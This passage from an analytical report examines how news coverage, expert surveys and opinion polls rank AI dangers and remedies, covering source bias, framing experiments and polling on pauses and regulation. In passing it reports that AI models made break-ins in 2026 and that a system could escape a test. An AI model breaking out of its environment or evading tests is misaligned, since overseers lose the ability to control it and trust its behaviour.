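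Saeri and colleagues suggest two reasons. Experts may have chosen risks that were on their minds but outside their own field, or they may have cared about harms that the severity scale does not capture. The second reason is plausible because the scale covers ten kinds of harm, from deaths to breaches of privacy, but not loneliness, emotional dependence or lost skills, which are much of what people fear from overreliance. Whether the press neglects overreliance therefore depends on whether its coverage is compared with the risks experts chose or with their severity ratings.

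Comparing coverage with academic writing produces different omissions. Allaham and colleagues compared their figures with the share of the MIT database's source papers that mention each domain. Misinformation ranked last of the seven domains, appearing in 46% of the papers, so by that measure the press gives it more prominence than researchers do. But the Delphi panel put false information among the five most severe risks, and by that measure the same coverage seems quite reasonable.

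The expert panel has biases too. About 79% of its members came from Europe or North America, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do. A bias that raised all 24 scores equally would not change the severity ranking, but a different group of specialists rated each risk, so the ranking may partly reflect which specialists are the most pessimistic.

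### Why incident databases cannot settle the matter

Counting past harms avoids relying on opinions, but it provides little independent check on press coverage because the main incident databases get their cases largely from the press. The OECD's monitor uses news articles, and Allaham and colleagues note that many of the AI Incident Database's sources are newspaper articles. The MIT AI Risk Initiative likewise describes its tracker as a record of reported incidents. A harm that no journalist notices will usually be missing from all three.

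News coverage also influenced the search by Allaham and colleagues, who took 31 of their 40 search phrases from *New York Times* articles about AI and the other nine from reports in the AI Incident Database. None of the 40 mentions market power, electricity or data centres, so an article on those subjects would turn up only if it also used one of the phrases, such as "artificial intelligence".

Better reporting would solve only part of the problem, because incident databases can only record events. A chatbot's bad advice to a patient has a date and a victim, but a company can gain control of a market over ten years without the harm occurring on any particular day. Editors can look harder for events, as the AI Incident Database's editors did in Kosovo, but what they find depends on where they look. Companies sometimes report incidents themselves, as Anthropic and Meta did with their models'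 break-ins, but they decide what to disclose.

### Fault or reasonable selection

The agenda-setting argument against omitting risks from coverage is that voters cannot weigh a danger they have never read about, ask a candidate what to do about it, or press a government to act on it. The Delphi results strengthen this argument. Experts judged AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable to almost every risk, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies high responsibility for reducing those risks, alongside the developers of general-purpose AI.

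Commercial motives may also determine what coverage leaves out. The scholars whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed in 2020 said that everyday stories about AI get less coverage because they are less sensational and so attract less attention and advertising. But many of the missing stories they had in mind were about what people might want from AI, such as help with gardening or care for the elderly. This shows that news values can keep subjects out of coverage, but not that they keep out the dangers experts rank highest.

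Editors can reply that news reports events. The experts were forecasting the next five years, while a reporter usually needs something that happened this week. No AI had caused a catastrophe by October 2024, when both news studies end, and a newspaper running daily stories on the possibility would soon have run out of new material. Coverage changed once there were events to report. After the break-ins and the insiders' warnings of 2026, Zahn put loss of control first among AI threats, and the Clark Center Forum, which polls economists, wrote in *AI Risks* (2026) that AI risk "seems to have gone mainstream".

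This defence works well for dangerous capabilities but much less well for concentration of power and environmental harm. Data centres already use large amounts of electricity, and one of the experts argued that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. These harms are gradual, which makes them harder to report, but journalists can cover them without waiting for a single event. In 2016, ProPublica made news by publishing its own analysis of court risk scores.

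News coverage of the Delphi study could have featured any of its 24 risks. PPC Land gave environmental harm a separate heading. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) led with dangerous capabilities, and the rest of its headline read "One In Five Think It Could Develop" them. The experts were not asked whether AI could develop them. About a fifth named dangerous capabilities as a top concern, and the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from them was also about a fifth. More experts named power centralization, which the headline does not mention.

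## Who is quoted and which remedies they offer

Reporters learn about many AI dangers from people who often have a stake in what they say. A chief executive launching a product has little reason to volunteer its faults or to ask for a law against them. The main content analyses have counted either the sources in AI coverage or the remedies, but not both in the same articles, so the link between who is quoted and which remedies appear is partly guesswork.

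### The weight of industry

*An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), a Reuters Institute study by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry, according to the institute's summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A third of the sources came from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, which was nearly twice the share of academics and six times the share of government. One article in eight mentioned Elon Musk.

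Outlets often presented AI products as competent answers to public problems, from cancer to renewable energy to coffee delivery. Journalists and commentators rarely asked whether AI was the best answer. Brennen argued that such coverage makes AI look like a private commercial matter and leaves little room for public action. If AI appears mainly as a cure for cancer, a rule that delays it can look like an obstacle to treatment.

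Academics made up 17% of the sources, but they were not necessarily independent of industry. In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) studied the 150 most-cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. They counted how often 34 British and 80 American outlets had mentioned each one since 1980. The 16% with industry ties received 64.8% of the news mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. More than half of the 300 had no news mentions.

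These figures do not show that working for a company brings press attention. Large technology companies have large press offices, but they also hire scholars who are already well known. Some journalists told the researchers that they go back to people who speak well, and some admitted reusing quotations from press releases and other outlets. Both habits would concentrate attention on a few people, whoever employed them. The sample consists of people who listed AI or a related technique as their specialism on Google Scholar, so it probably leaves out most of the lawyers and social scientists who study AI, who might be more likely to recommend a law.

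### Tone and the speaker's stake

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, asked a narrower question about whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion. They counted both companies selling a tool and university researchers developing one as having a stake in it. Three graduate students coded 208 articles published from July 2021 to June 2022: 100 from *The Wall Street Journal*, 60 from *The New York Times* and 48 from *The Washington Post*. Four in five articles quoted someone with a stake, and a quarter quoted nobody else.

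| People quoted | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake, or nobody at all | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The gap between the first and last rows is far too large to be chance, but the choice of sources may not have caused it. Coverage of a product launch naturally quotes the people who made the product, while an investigation of a harmful system may quote only its victims and critics. The last row also includes articles that quote no one, some of which may be opinion columns.

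Coverage also differed by newspaper. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% in *The New York Times* still focused mainly on costs, compared with 7% in *The Wall Street Journal*. The *Times* figure was higher because its journalists added their own criticism.

Articles that quoted politicians, former employees or activists were more critical. Costs were the main focus of 63% of the 35 articles that quoted someone from government and 56% of the 32 that quoted a former employee, such as Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company dismissed her. Only eight articles quoted activists, and seven of those were mainly about costs.

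In the sample, which ends five months before ChatGPT's release, only a few articles mention extinction and five mention mass job loss. Working for a tech company is no longer a good sign that a source is optimistic about AI. Some of the most prominent extinction warnings of September 2026 came from a researcher who was leaving Anthropic and a team leader who still worked there. A study that coded both as industry sources would put them in the same category as an executive announcing a new phone.

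### Remedies in articles about AI ethics

In *AI in the headlines*, Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević (2020) recorded both the concerns and the recommendations in articles about AI. They searched a news database for English-language items that used "artificial intelligence" or a similar term near a word such as "ethics" or "moral". After removing duplicates and irrelevant items, they had 254 articles from 2014 to October 2018. About two thirds had a neutral or balanced tone, 55 were critical and 26 were enthusiastic.

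Nearly every article raised an ethical issue, but 46 of them (18%) offered no recommendation. The two most common recommendations, to develop ethical guidelines (28 mentions) and to hold a public debate (27), don't commit anyone to a particular change. Recommendations for regulation outnumbered those against it 31 to 5, although the 31 also included slower deployment of AI and forms of control outside government.

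Prejudice was the most common issue, with 57 mentions, but only three recommendations dealt specifically with bias, for example by building controls for it into the models. Ouchchy and colleagues concluded that the coverage was sophisticated in tone but not yet in content. This judgment is slightly harsh, because general remedies can help with specific harms. Fourteen recommendations called for more transparency, which would make a biased hiring program easier to detect, and a general law on AI could cover discrimination. Still, a reader who learned about such a program would seldom have found a remedy designed for it.

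### Five kinds of remedy

Remedies for AI dangers differ in who has to act and how much has to change. The table sorts them into five kinds and shows the harms each seems to fit best.

| Kind of remedy | Example | Harms that tend to bring it along |
|---|---|---|
| Individual caution | Checking a caller's identity before sending money | Scams and deepfakes, under the heading of misuse |
| Company self-restraint | A code of ethics or an internal ethics committee | Bias and privacy, under the heading of ethics |
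| Technical fixes | Bias controls, kill switches | Bias, malfunctions and escaped agents, as faults of the system |
| Government rules | Compulsory audits, a right to sue | Present harms with identifiable victims, and concentrated power |
| Slowing or stopping development | A pause in training stronger models | Loss of control and extinction |

The kinds of remedy overlap, since a government can require a technical fix or ban a line of research. The third column is mostly plausible reasoning, because none of these content analyses reported which remedies appeared alongside which harms.

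Individual caution can help against scams because the victim can hang up, but a loan applicant cannot be careful about a model she never sees. The ten most common recommendations in the study by Ouchchy and colleagues do not include individual caution, but their search for ethical issues would have missed most consumer advice about fraud.

There is slightly better evidence that popular writing favors company self-restraint. Ethical guidelines, ethics committees and calls for companies to take responsibility account for 52 of the 152 mentions in that top ten, compared with 12 for general government involvement, though some of the guidelines may have been meant for governments or professional bodies. This suggests that discussions framed around ethics tend to propose ethical codes. Confirming it would require a similar count for articles that cover the same harms without using the word "ethics".

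Journalists rarely presented bias with a technical fix, although it looks like a fault that engineers could repair. Only three technical recommendations were specific to bias. Even if all three came from articles about prejudice, about 95% of the articles that raised the issue had no such recommendation.

Government rules seem to suit present harms, which already have victims and culprits. Ouchchy and colleagues did not report which harms the 31 recommendations for regulation in their study addressed, so the figure is not evidence for or against this view. Vicsek and colleagues found concerns about power, regulation and oversight in 27% of their articles but did not code remedies.

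The evidence linking warnings of extinction to calls for a halt in development comes from close reading of letters and books. Even there the link is loose, because the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 named no remedy. Ouchchy and colleagues grouped slower deployment with other regulation, and their sample ends more than four years before the pause letter. A new count of coverage since 2023 could test this link more easily than the other links between dangers and remedies, because writers who want a pause usually say so.

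### Which frames moved people towards collective remedies

Other researchers have started with readers instead of articles. In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that advises campaigners on communication, reports its findings on how to build support for collective remedies, such as regulation and public oversight, which individuals cannot achieve by being careful.

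The institute describes four unhelpful habits of thought. People see technology as progress that makes life easier, so harm looks like an exception. They picture AI as a rival to humanity and overlook the people who choose its data and use its results. They treat it as a consumer product, so the main social question becomes who can afford it. And they regard the machine as objective, so they blame any harm on "bad actors" who use it. This last habit resembles grouping harms under misuse, and the institute argues that it leads people to underestimate the need to regulate the industry.

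To find wording that would counter these habits, researchers ran three online survey experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. They randomly assigned each person either to read one of 32 short messages or to go straight to the questions. The messages included definitions of AI, appeals to values such as justice and fairness, descriptions of an economy "rigged" by corporations, and metaphors in which AI "echoes" or "amplifies" society's biases. They also held 100 short interviews and six group discussions with 36 people in all.

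The survey results concern people's understanding of AI. When the echo metaphor was combined with a point about who holds power, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 6.5% higher than in the group that read nothing. The difference was 1.75% with the echo metaphor alone. Messages about the people involved at every stage of AI development reduced the belief that AI does not need humans by roughly 4% to 6%.

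The surveys also included questions about policies, such as independent audits of training data, a right to sue over harmful products and more money to enforce bans on racially biased AI. The FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement prints these questions, but none of its four graphs of results covers policy support, so the published data don't show whether any of the 32 messages raised support for a law.

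The evidence on remedies comes from the interviews, in which people talked about AI, read a message and then talked again. After reading about the power of corporations and other interests, participants were more inclined to suggest systemic solutions such as transparency about data and better regulation of the industry. The institute reports a similar shift after appeals to justice. After reading the amplifier metaphor, participants suggested a more mixed set of remedies, including regulation, training for programmers, media literacy lessons for the public and notices on AI that uses biased information.

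Interviews of this kind have no comparison group, and some of the messages included the remedy. One of the texts about power ended by calling on readers to hold corporations accountable, so a participant who then proposed accountability may have been repeating the text. The FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for advocates, states without qualification that framing AI as an issue of power "increases support for regulation and oversight". This may be true, but the published surveys do not establish it.

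The survey findings have weaknesses too. The participants came from opt-in panels, though with quotas to match the population. The researchers also tested 32 messages on about five sets of questions, which makes around 160 comparisons. About eight of these would pass the usual 5% test even if no message had any effect. The institute looked for patterns across its methods, which offers some protection against such flukes, but it published only the results that support its recommendations.

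What counts as success also depends on which dangers one thinks matter. The institute regards fear of an AI takeover as a misconception and recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, without awareness or consciousness. In interviews and group discussions, this definition calmed people who had expected AI to take over and turned the conversation to harms that humans could control. People who worry mainly about biased policing software would welcome that result, but those who worry about loss of control could object that a system can escape from a test without being conscious, and that reassured people may have less interest in rules for such systems.

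The surveys ended more than three years before the break-ins of 2026, so they cannot show whether the definition would still reassure people. One question did combine the two sets of concerns. It asked how strongly people supported halting existing companies' use and development of AI until its effects on human rights had been independently assessed. A halt is usually associated with extinction, but here the reason for it was harm to vulnerable people. The institute has not published the answers.

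## How polls rank AI dangers and safety measures

Polls can show which AI dangers people put first and which laws they would accept, but the order depends on how the pollster asks. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an American poll from September, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when interviewers asked which of two dangers worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that they expected no harm to humanity.

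A newspaper could accurately report either that nearly three quarters of Americans are concerned about human survival or that Americans worry more about misuse than about rogue machines. Quinnipiac put the 73% figure on survival in its headline and the 52% figure on misuse in the text. Quinnipiac computer scientist Brian O'Neill, quoted in the same release, put more weight on the fear of misuse.

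The two results are compatible because the survival question, like the 2023 extinction statement, did not specify a cause, so someone worried about misuse would belong in both the 73% and the 52%. The 73% also includes people who were only somewhat concerned about something that "could potentially" happen. About half of the 73% (38% of all adults) said they were very concerned.

### Three ways to ask

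With a rating scale, people say how much each danger worries them, one danger at a time. They don't have to choose between dangers, so several can each worry a majority. In an April 2025 poll described in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 65% of Americans expected AI to increase the spread of false information, and 56% worried that it would threaten the future of humanity. Ratings show how widespread a worry is, but they are weak evidence of what people want the government to do first.

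A forced choice makes people set priorities, though only among the options the pollster wrote. It also hides how strongly they feel. Someone terrified of both misuse and rogue agents has to pick one, as does someone barely bothered by either, and the pollster counts their answers equally.

An open question gives no options to choose from, so people answer in their own words. The answers show which dangers come to mind without help, but people may also fear dangers they did not think to mention.

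Wording also matters within each form. Two weeks before Quinnipiac released its figures, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk of that outcome. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published the same week, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Because polls use so many versions of the question, the difference between 56% in April 2025 and 73% in September 2026 is not good evidence that fear for humanity's future has grown.

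### Concern since 2021

Changes over time are easier to see when one pollster repeats the same question. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 37% were more concerned in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. The figure rose to 52% by the summer of 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The share who were more excited fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

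In 2021 Pew prefaced the question with a short definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs". It later changed the wording. Results barely differed between the first two surveys, so the new wording probably explains little of the later rise.

Almost all of the increase came in the eight months after ChatGPT's launch. In the same period AI news multiplied, Ryazanov and colleagues found that danger took up more of it, and the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared. Agenda-setting would predict this pattern, but millions of people were also trying a chatbot for the first time, and it is impossible to tell from Pew's figures how much each contributed. The overall figure did not rise during the three years of heavy coverage that followed. Pew's latest survey ended on 28 June 2026, before the break-ins and the insiders' warnings, so it cannot show whether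 those changed anyone's mind.

The share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years did rise in that time, from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports similar pessimism about jobs and inequality in Pew's survey of 37 countries.

How many people seem to like AI depends heavily on the answers a poll offers. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys from 2026 for Our World in Data. Pew offers a middle answer, which 37% chose, while 9% were more excited than concerned. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, and 34% said more good and 55% more harm. The same poll also had people rate their concern and excitement separately. Texas Scorecard (2026) reported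 that 80% were at least somewhat concerned and 35% at least somewhat excited, so many people must have been both.

Critics of AI outnumbered its supporters in all five of Roser's surveys. Strong feelings were also mostly negative. In an Ipsos poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

### Who takes part and who pays

Roser used only surveys with probability samples, which excluded the many polls of opt-in panels. To show how opt-in polls can go wrong, he cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its own randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

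Universities, charities and news organisations are behind most of the probability polls:

- Quinnipiac calls random landline and mobile numbers. Quinnipiac University (2026) states that the university pays for all of its polls.
- The Pew Charitable Trusts are the Pew Research Center's main funder, according to Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*. The June 2026 survey had 3,488 participants.
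- The AP-NORC Center brings together the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, presents its poll of 2,140 adults from late September.
- The Annenberg Public Policy Center belongs to the University of Pennsylvania. For Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), it had the research company SSRS survey 1,330 citizens in February and March.
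- Fox News uses a Democratic polling firm and a Republican one together. For Fox News (2026), they interviewed 1,001 randomly selected registered voters in April.

The AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that polls on AI regulation, surveys an opt-in panel and weights the answers to match the population. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the results of a survey of 1,007 likely voters that the institute wrote and ran in June 2026. In defence of its method, the institute cites a 2023 test in which YouGov, which polls for *The Economist* and CBS News, repeated some of the institute's questions and got similar answers. But YouGov also uses a weighted opt-in panel, so the two could share the same bias.

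The institute found that 56% of voters were more concerned than excited, which is close to Pew's overall result, but the two surveys' results by age differ. In the institute's survey, concern rose from 41% among voters aged 18 to 34 to 73% among those aged 65 and over. Pew Research Center (2026) found hardly any age gap, with 55% of adults under 30 more concerned than excited, about the same as among people over 65.

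Sampling may not be the only reason, since the institute surveyed likely voters and worded its question differently. Polls with probability samples also disagree about age. Fox News found voters aged 65 and over more likely than those under 30 to think AI use was moving too fast, while the AP-NORC poll found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. Roser's Holocaust example is also about young respondents, whose answers in opt-in polls deserve the most caution.

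### Dangers on the list and dangers left off

A poll can rank only the dangers its designers included. AP-NORC asked how important six goals should be in the government's approach to AI, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the results in order. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also gave that rating to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China.

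The list of six goals covered some of the concerns people raised in interviews with the Associated Press, but not others. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks, which fits the goal of protecting workers. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, wanted the government to protect children and privacy. Neither concern was among the six goals, so the question doesn't show how many Americans agree with her.

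The table shows which dangers or effects some of the main questions of 2026 covered.

| Question | What it covered | Examples of what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University: which worries you more? | Harm by people using AI, harm by autonomous agents | Lost jobs, bias, the environment |
| AP-NORC, in Labow: six goals for government | Human control, workers, the environment, the economy, innovation, competition with China | Bias, fraud, privacy, harm to children |
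| Annenberg Public Policy Center: expected effects in seven areas | Medical research, government, the arts, the economy, mental health, utility bills, relations with China | Loss of control, cyberattacks, bias |
| Pew Research Center: effect over 20 years | The number of jobs | All other harms |
| AI Policy Institute: guardrails or no regulation | Bioweapons, AI that evades human control | Lost jobs, bias, fraud |

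None of these questions mentions discrimination, although it appeared in a fifth of the news articles in the six-country study by Allaham and colleagues. The reporting that began with ProPublica's investigation of court software has had more influence on newspapers than on these polls. Legislators therefore can't tell from the polls whether the public ranks bias low.

Annenberg's list is unusual because it includes possible benefits. Of the respondents, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, compared with 24% for the effectiveness of government, 22% for the creative arts, 19% for the economy, 17% for mental health, 14% for household utility costs and 5% for relations between the United States and China. People who think AI will raise their electricity bill may also think it will help cure diseases, and their answer to a question about AI in general would combine the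 two opinions.

The near-tie between human control and jobs in the AP-NORC poll is relevant to the distraction hypothesis, which holds that worry about rogue AI drives out worry about present harms. If that were true, one might expect few people to give both high priority. But respondents could rate both highly without having to choose between them, and a single poll cannot show how much people would have worried about one without the other.

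### Whether AI comes to mind at all

Open questions measure salience better. The best open-question evidence on AI predates the current models. In the summer of 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and their funders, asked 1,452 British adults on an opt-in panel to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. The researchers sorted the answers into categories with a language model and checked the results by hand.

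After weighting, an estimated 9% of British adults would name AI. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42% and pandemics at 37%. Asteroids and other cosmic events reached 25%. As in news studies, the choice of categories affects the ranking. If all answers about war and weapons are grouped together, they come first with 75%.

In a 2023 YouGov poll, British people instead picked up to three causes from a list, and 17% chose AI or robots. Climate change scored lower on YouGov's list (38%) than in the open answers, partly because nearly everyone in the Rethink Priorities survey gave three answers, while most of YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen two. AI still scored higher on the list. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until they see it among the options, or may think of it but worry about looking silly.

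In response to similar open questions, about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people included AI among their top three causes of extinction, according to the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit.

These figures are unprompted in that the question did not mention AI, but it did ask about extinction, so the 9% does not show how often AI comes to mind when people think about their country's problems. Asking what the government should concentrate on, as McCombs and Shaw asked voters in 1968, would be a better test.

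The closest measure for 2026 comes from polls that asked American voters to choose the biggest issue facing the country from a list. In June, the polling firm Echelon Insights (2026) found that 1% chose AI first and another 3% chose it second. Cost of living ranked highest, with 29% choosing it first and 46% choosing it first or second. In a July survey with the same question, published by Puck (2026), 2% chose AI first and 4% chose it first or second.

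The list of 16 issues may understate concern about AI. A voter who expects to lose her job to AI could choose "jobs and the economy", and one who blames a data centre for his electricity bill could choose "cost of living". But because AI was on the list, more people may have chosen it than would have named it unprompted. Both surveys took place before the extinction warnings of September.

Most Americans say AI worries them, but very few said in the summer of 2026 that it mattered more than anything else. The gap would be wide even if many more had said so. A member of Congress who opposed a popular AI law could therefore expect to lose few votes over it. That may change, since 74% of the likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey expected AI to become a more important political issue.

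### Slowing down or stopping

In September, Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Of those polled, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing it down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. The CBS News poll that month led to a similar headline, that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

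Other pollsters have asked only whether the present speed is right. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. The February figure in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) was 63%, even though Pew also let people say they were not sure, as 16% did. About six in ten voters in the Fox News poll said the use of AI was moving too quickly. Because these results are so similar, the events of the summer probably did not change this opinion much, though the comparison is rough because the pollsters and answer options differed.

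Support for a halt, in contrast, varies widely. In a poll published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until its safety is proven. The institute has campaigned for such a pause since 2023. Its respondents could only support the pause or not. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose a slowdown instead, and the share who wanted to stop was less than half as large. The institute's question also required safety to be "proven", a stricter test than Quinnipiac's "can be evaluated".

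The two figures suggest that many people who say yes to a pause would accept less. The Future of Life Institute's poll also found nearly three quarters in favour of slow, heavily regulated development. Campaigners for a pause and campaigners for regulation could both claim majority support from the same survey.

### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute's June survey gives the clearest example of this effect, because it tested almost the same proposal against different alternatives. The proposal was a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's until research shows they would be safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of likely voters chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was "regulatory guardrails", which would require companies to protect their most advanced models against extreme risks, 21% chose the ban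 and 66% chose the guardrails.

Data centres show the same pattern. When the alternative was a local data centre with no rules on AI, 57% preferred a ban. When the centre came with guardrails and job protections, support for the ban fell to 38%. In Annenberg's survey, 49% opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, most often because of electricity costs and water use.

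The institute summarises its eight questions on federal oversight as showing support of between 59% and 78%, depending on the wording. The full questions, printed in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), suggest that wording is only part of the reason:

| Proposal | Support | Opposition or alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails rather than no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Compulsory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
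| Focus on safety review rather than AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, rather than light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Required rather than voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led rather than company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Government tests for national-security risks | 59% | 23% |

The top and bottom proposals are different policies, and they also faced very different opposition. The "no regulation" option described a world in which users take all the blame for illegal activity, with no argument in its favor. Before answering the question on national-security tests, people read critics' warnings that such tests could give the government too much influence over companies and slow American AI development. The 19-point gap therefore reflects the policies themselves, how the questions describe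 them and which objections the questions include.

Most of the institute's policy questions included such objections, which makes its majorities more convincing, but three of its most quoted results came from questions that did not. Voters agreed or disagreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch (86% agreed), that Congress should address the serious risk of losing control (84%), and that companies should not build AI smarter than people until they can show they can control it (82%). Some people tend to agree with any reasonable-sounding statement, and an off switch is hard to oppose when the question mentions no drawbacks. The statement about Congress also combined two claims, so a voter who thought the risk was small but wanted Congress to look into it had no accurate answer.

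Quinnipiac asked whether companies developing AI should have to meet independent standards even if this slowed development, and 86% were in favour and 9% against. That is stronger evidence of support than the 91% who thought it important for the country to establish "guardrails", because the standards question mentioned a downside and "guardrails" is a vague term.

### Safety against competition with China

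Opponents of regulation most often warn that it could cause the United States to fall behind China. When pollsters have asked voters to choose between safety and staying ahead, most have chosen safety. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports on an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by his own polling company, Change Research. A majority wanted stricter rules even if that might mean giving up the American lead. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports on a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured careful development to manage risks, and two in ten favoured moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

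These choices share a weakness, because "careful" is a more attractive word than "rapid" and the pollsters didn't tell respondents what losing the lead would involve. Other questions about China can give the opposite impression. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and letting developers innovate freely, 71% chose the first. In an earlier survey by Change Research, in March 2025, most voters wanted both to keep the American lead and to slow China down. Competition with China came last among AP-NORC's six goals, but people who rated it below human control may still care about it a lot.

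Polls show support for AI rules, but also distrust of both AI companies and the federal government. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in the Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey wanted states to have a role. Half would let states act until Congress passes a law, 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely, and only 16% wanted to bar them from regulating AI. In Annenberg's survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead.

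### Differences between the parties

The gap between Democrats and Republicans ranges from 24 points to almost nothing, depending on the question. The table lists results from 2026, with the widest gaps first.

| Opinion | Source | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) | 53% | 29% |
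| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 77% | 53% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, in Labow | 76% | 54% |
| Prefer a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation | AI Policy Institute | 73% | 56% |
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew, in Roser | 56% | 49% |
| Prefer guardrails to no regulation | AI Policy Institute | 82% | 77% |
| Support a formal safety review | AI Policy Institute | 64% | 66% |

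The parties differ most on how serious the risks are now, how fast companies are moving, and whether the government has done enough. They differ much less on whether there should be rules. A Republican who is satisfied with President Trump's record can still want safety reviews. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little.

Two other polls support this reading. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reported that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI.

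The AI Policy Institute went further and called partisan differences "negligible", reporting a widest gap of 11 points, on export controls. Its own data contain larger gaps, including 17 points on a ban versus no regulation and 14 points on banning local data centres versus allowing them without rules. The claim holds for the mostly moderate proposals that the institute chose to include in its comparison of the parties.

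The partisan gap on AI has also reversed. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) notes that in Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited. The parties were level in 2025, and Democrats were seven points ahead in June 2026. Rutgers found a similar reversal in confidence that AI will act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and August 2026, that confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while the overall figure hardly changed.

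The simplest explanation is that people judge a new technology partly by who is in power. A Democrat was president in 2021 and 2023, and a Republican is now. If so, a future change of president could reverse the parties' positions again, and a law that depends on one party's current alarm would have unreliable support. But the polls cannot rule out other causes, such as the closer ties between the technology industry and the Trump administration.

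Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. When Fox News asked voters in April which party would handle it better, 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, leaving almost nobody undecided. AP-NORC also let people say they trusted neither party, and 39% did, while 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans.

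## Whether stories about extinction reduce concern for present harms

Polls alone cannot test the distraction hypothesis, so two political scientists in Zurich ran three experiments on it in 2024. Their results count against its simplest form, in which readers who worry about extinction worry less about bias, deepfakes or lost jobs. Most people who call extinction stories a distraction also mean something broader.

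### The charge

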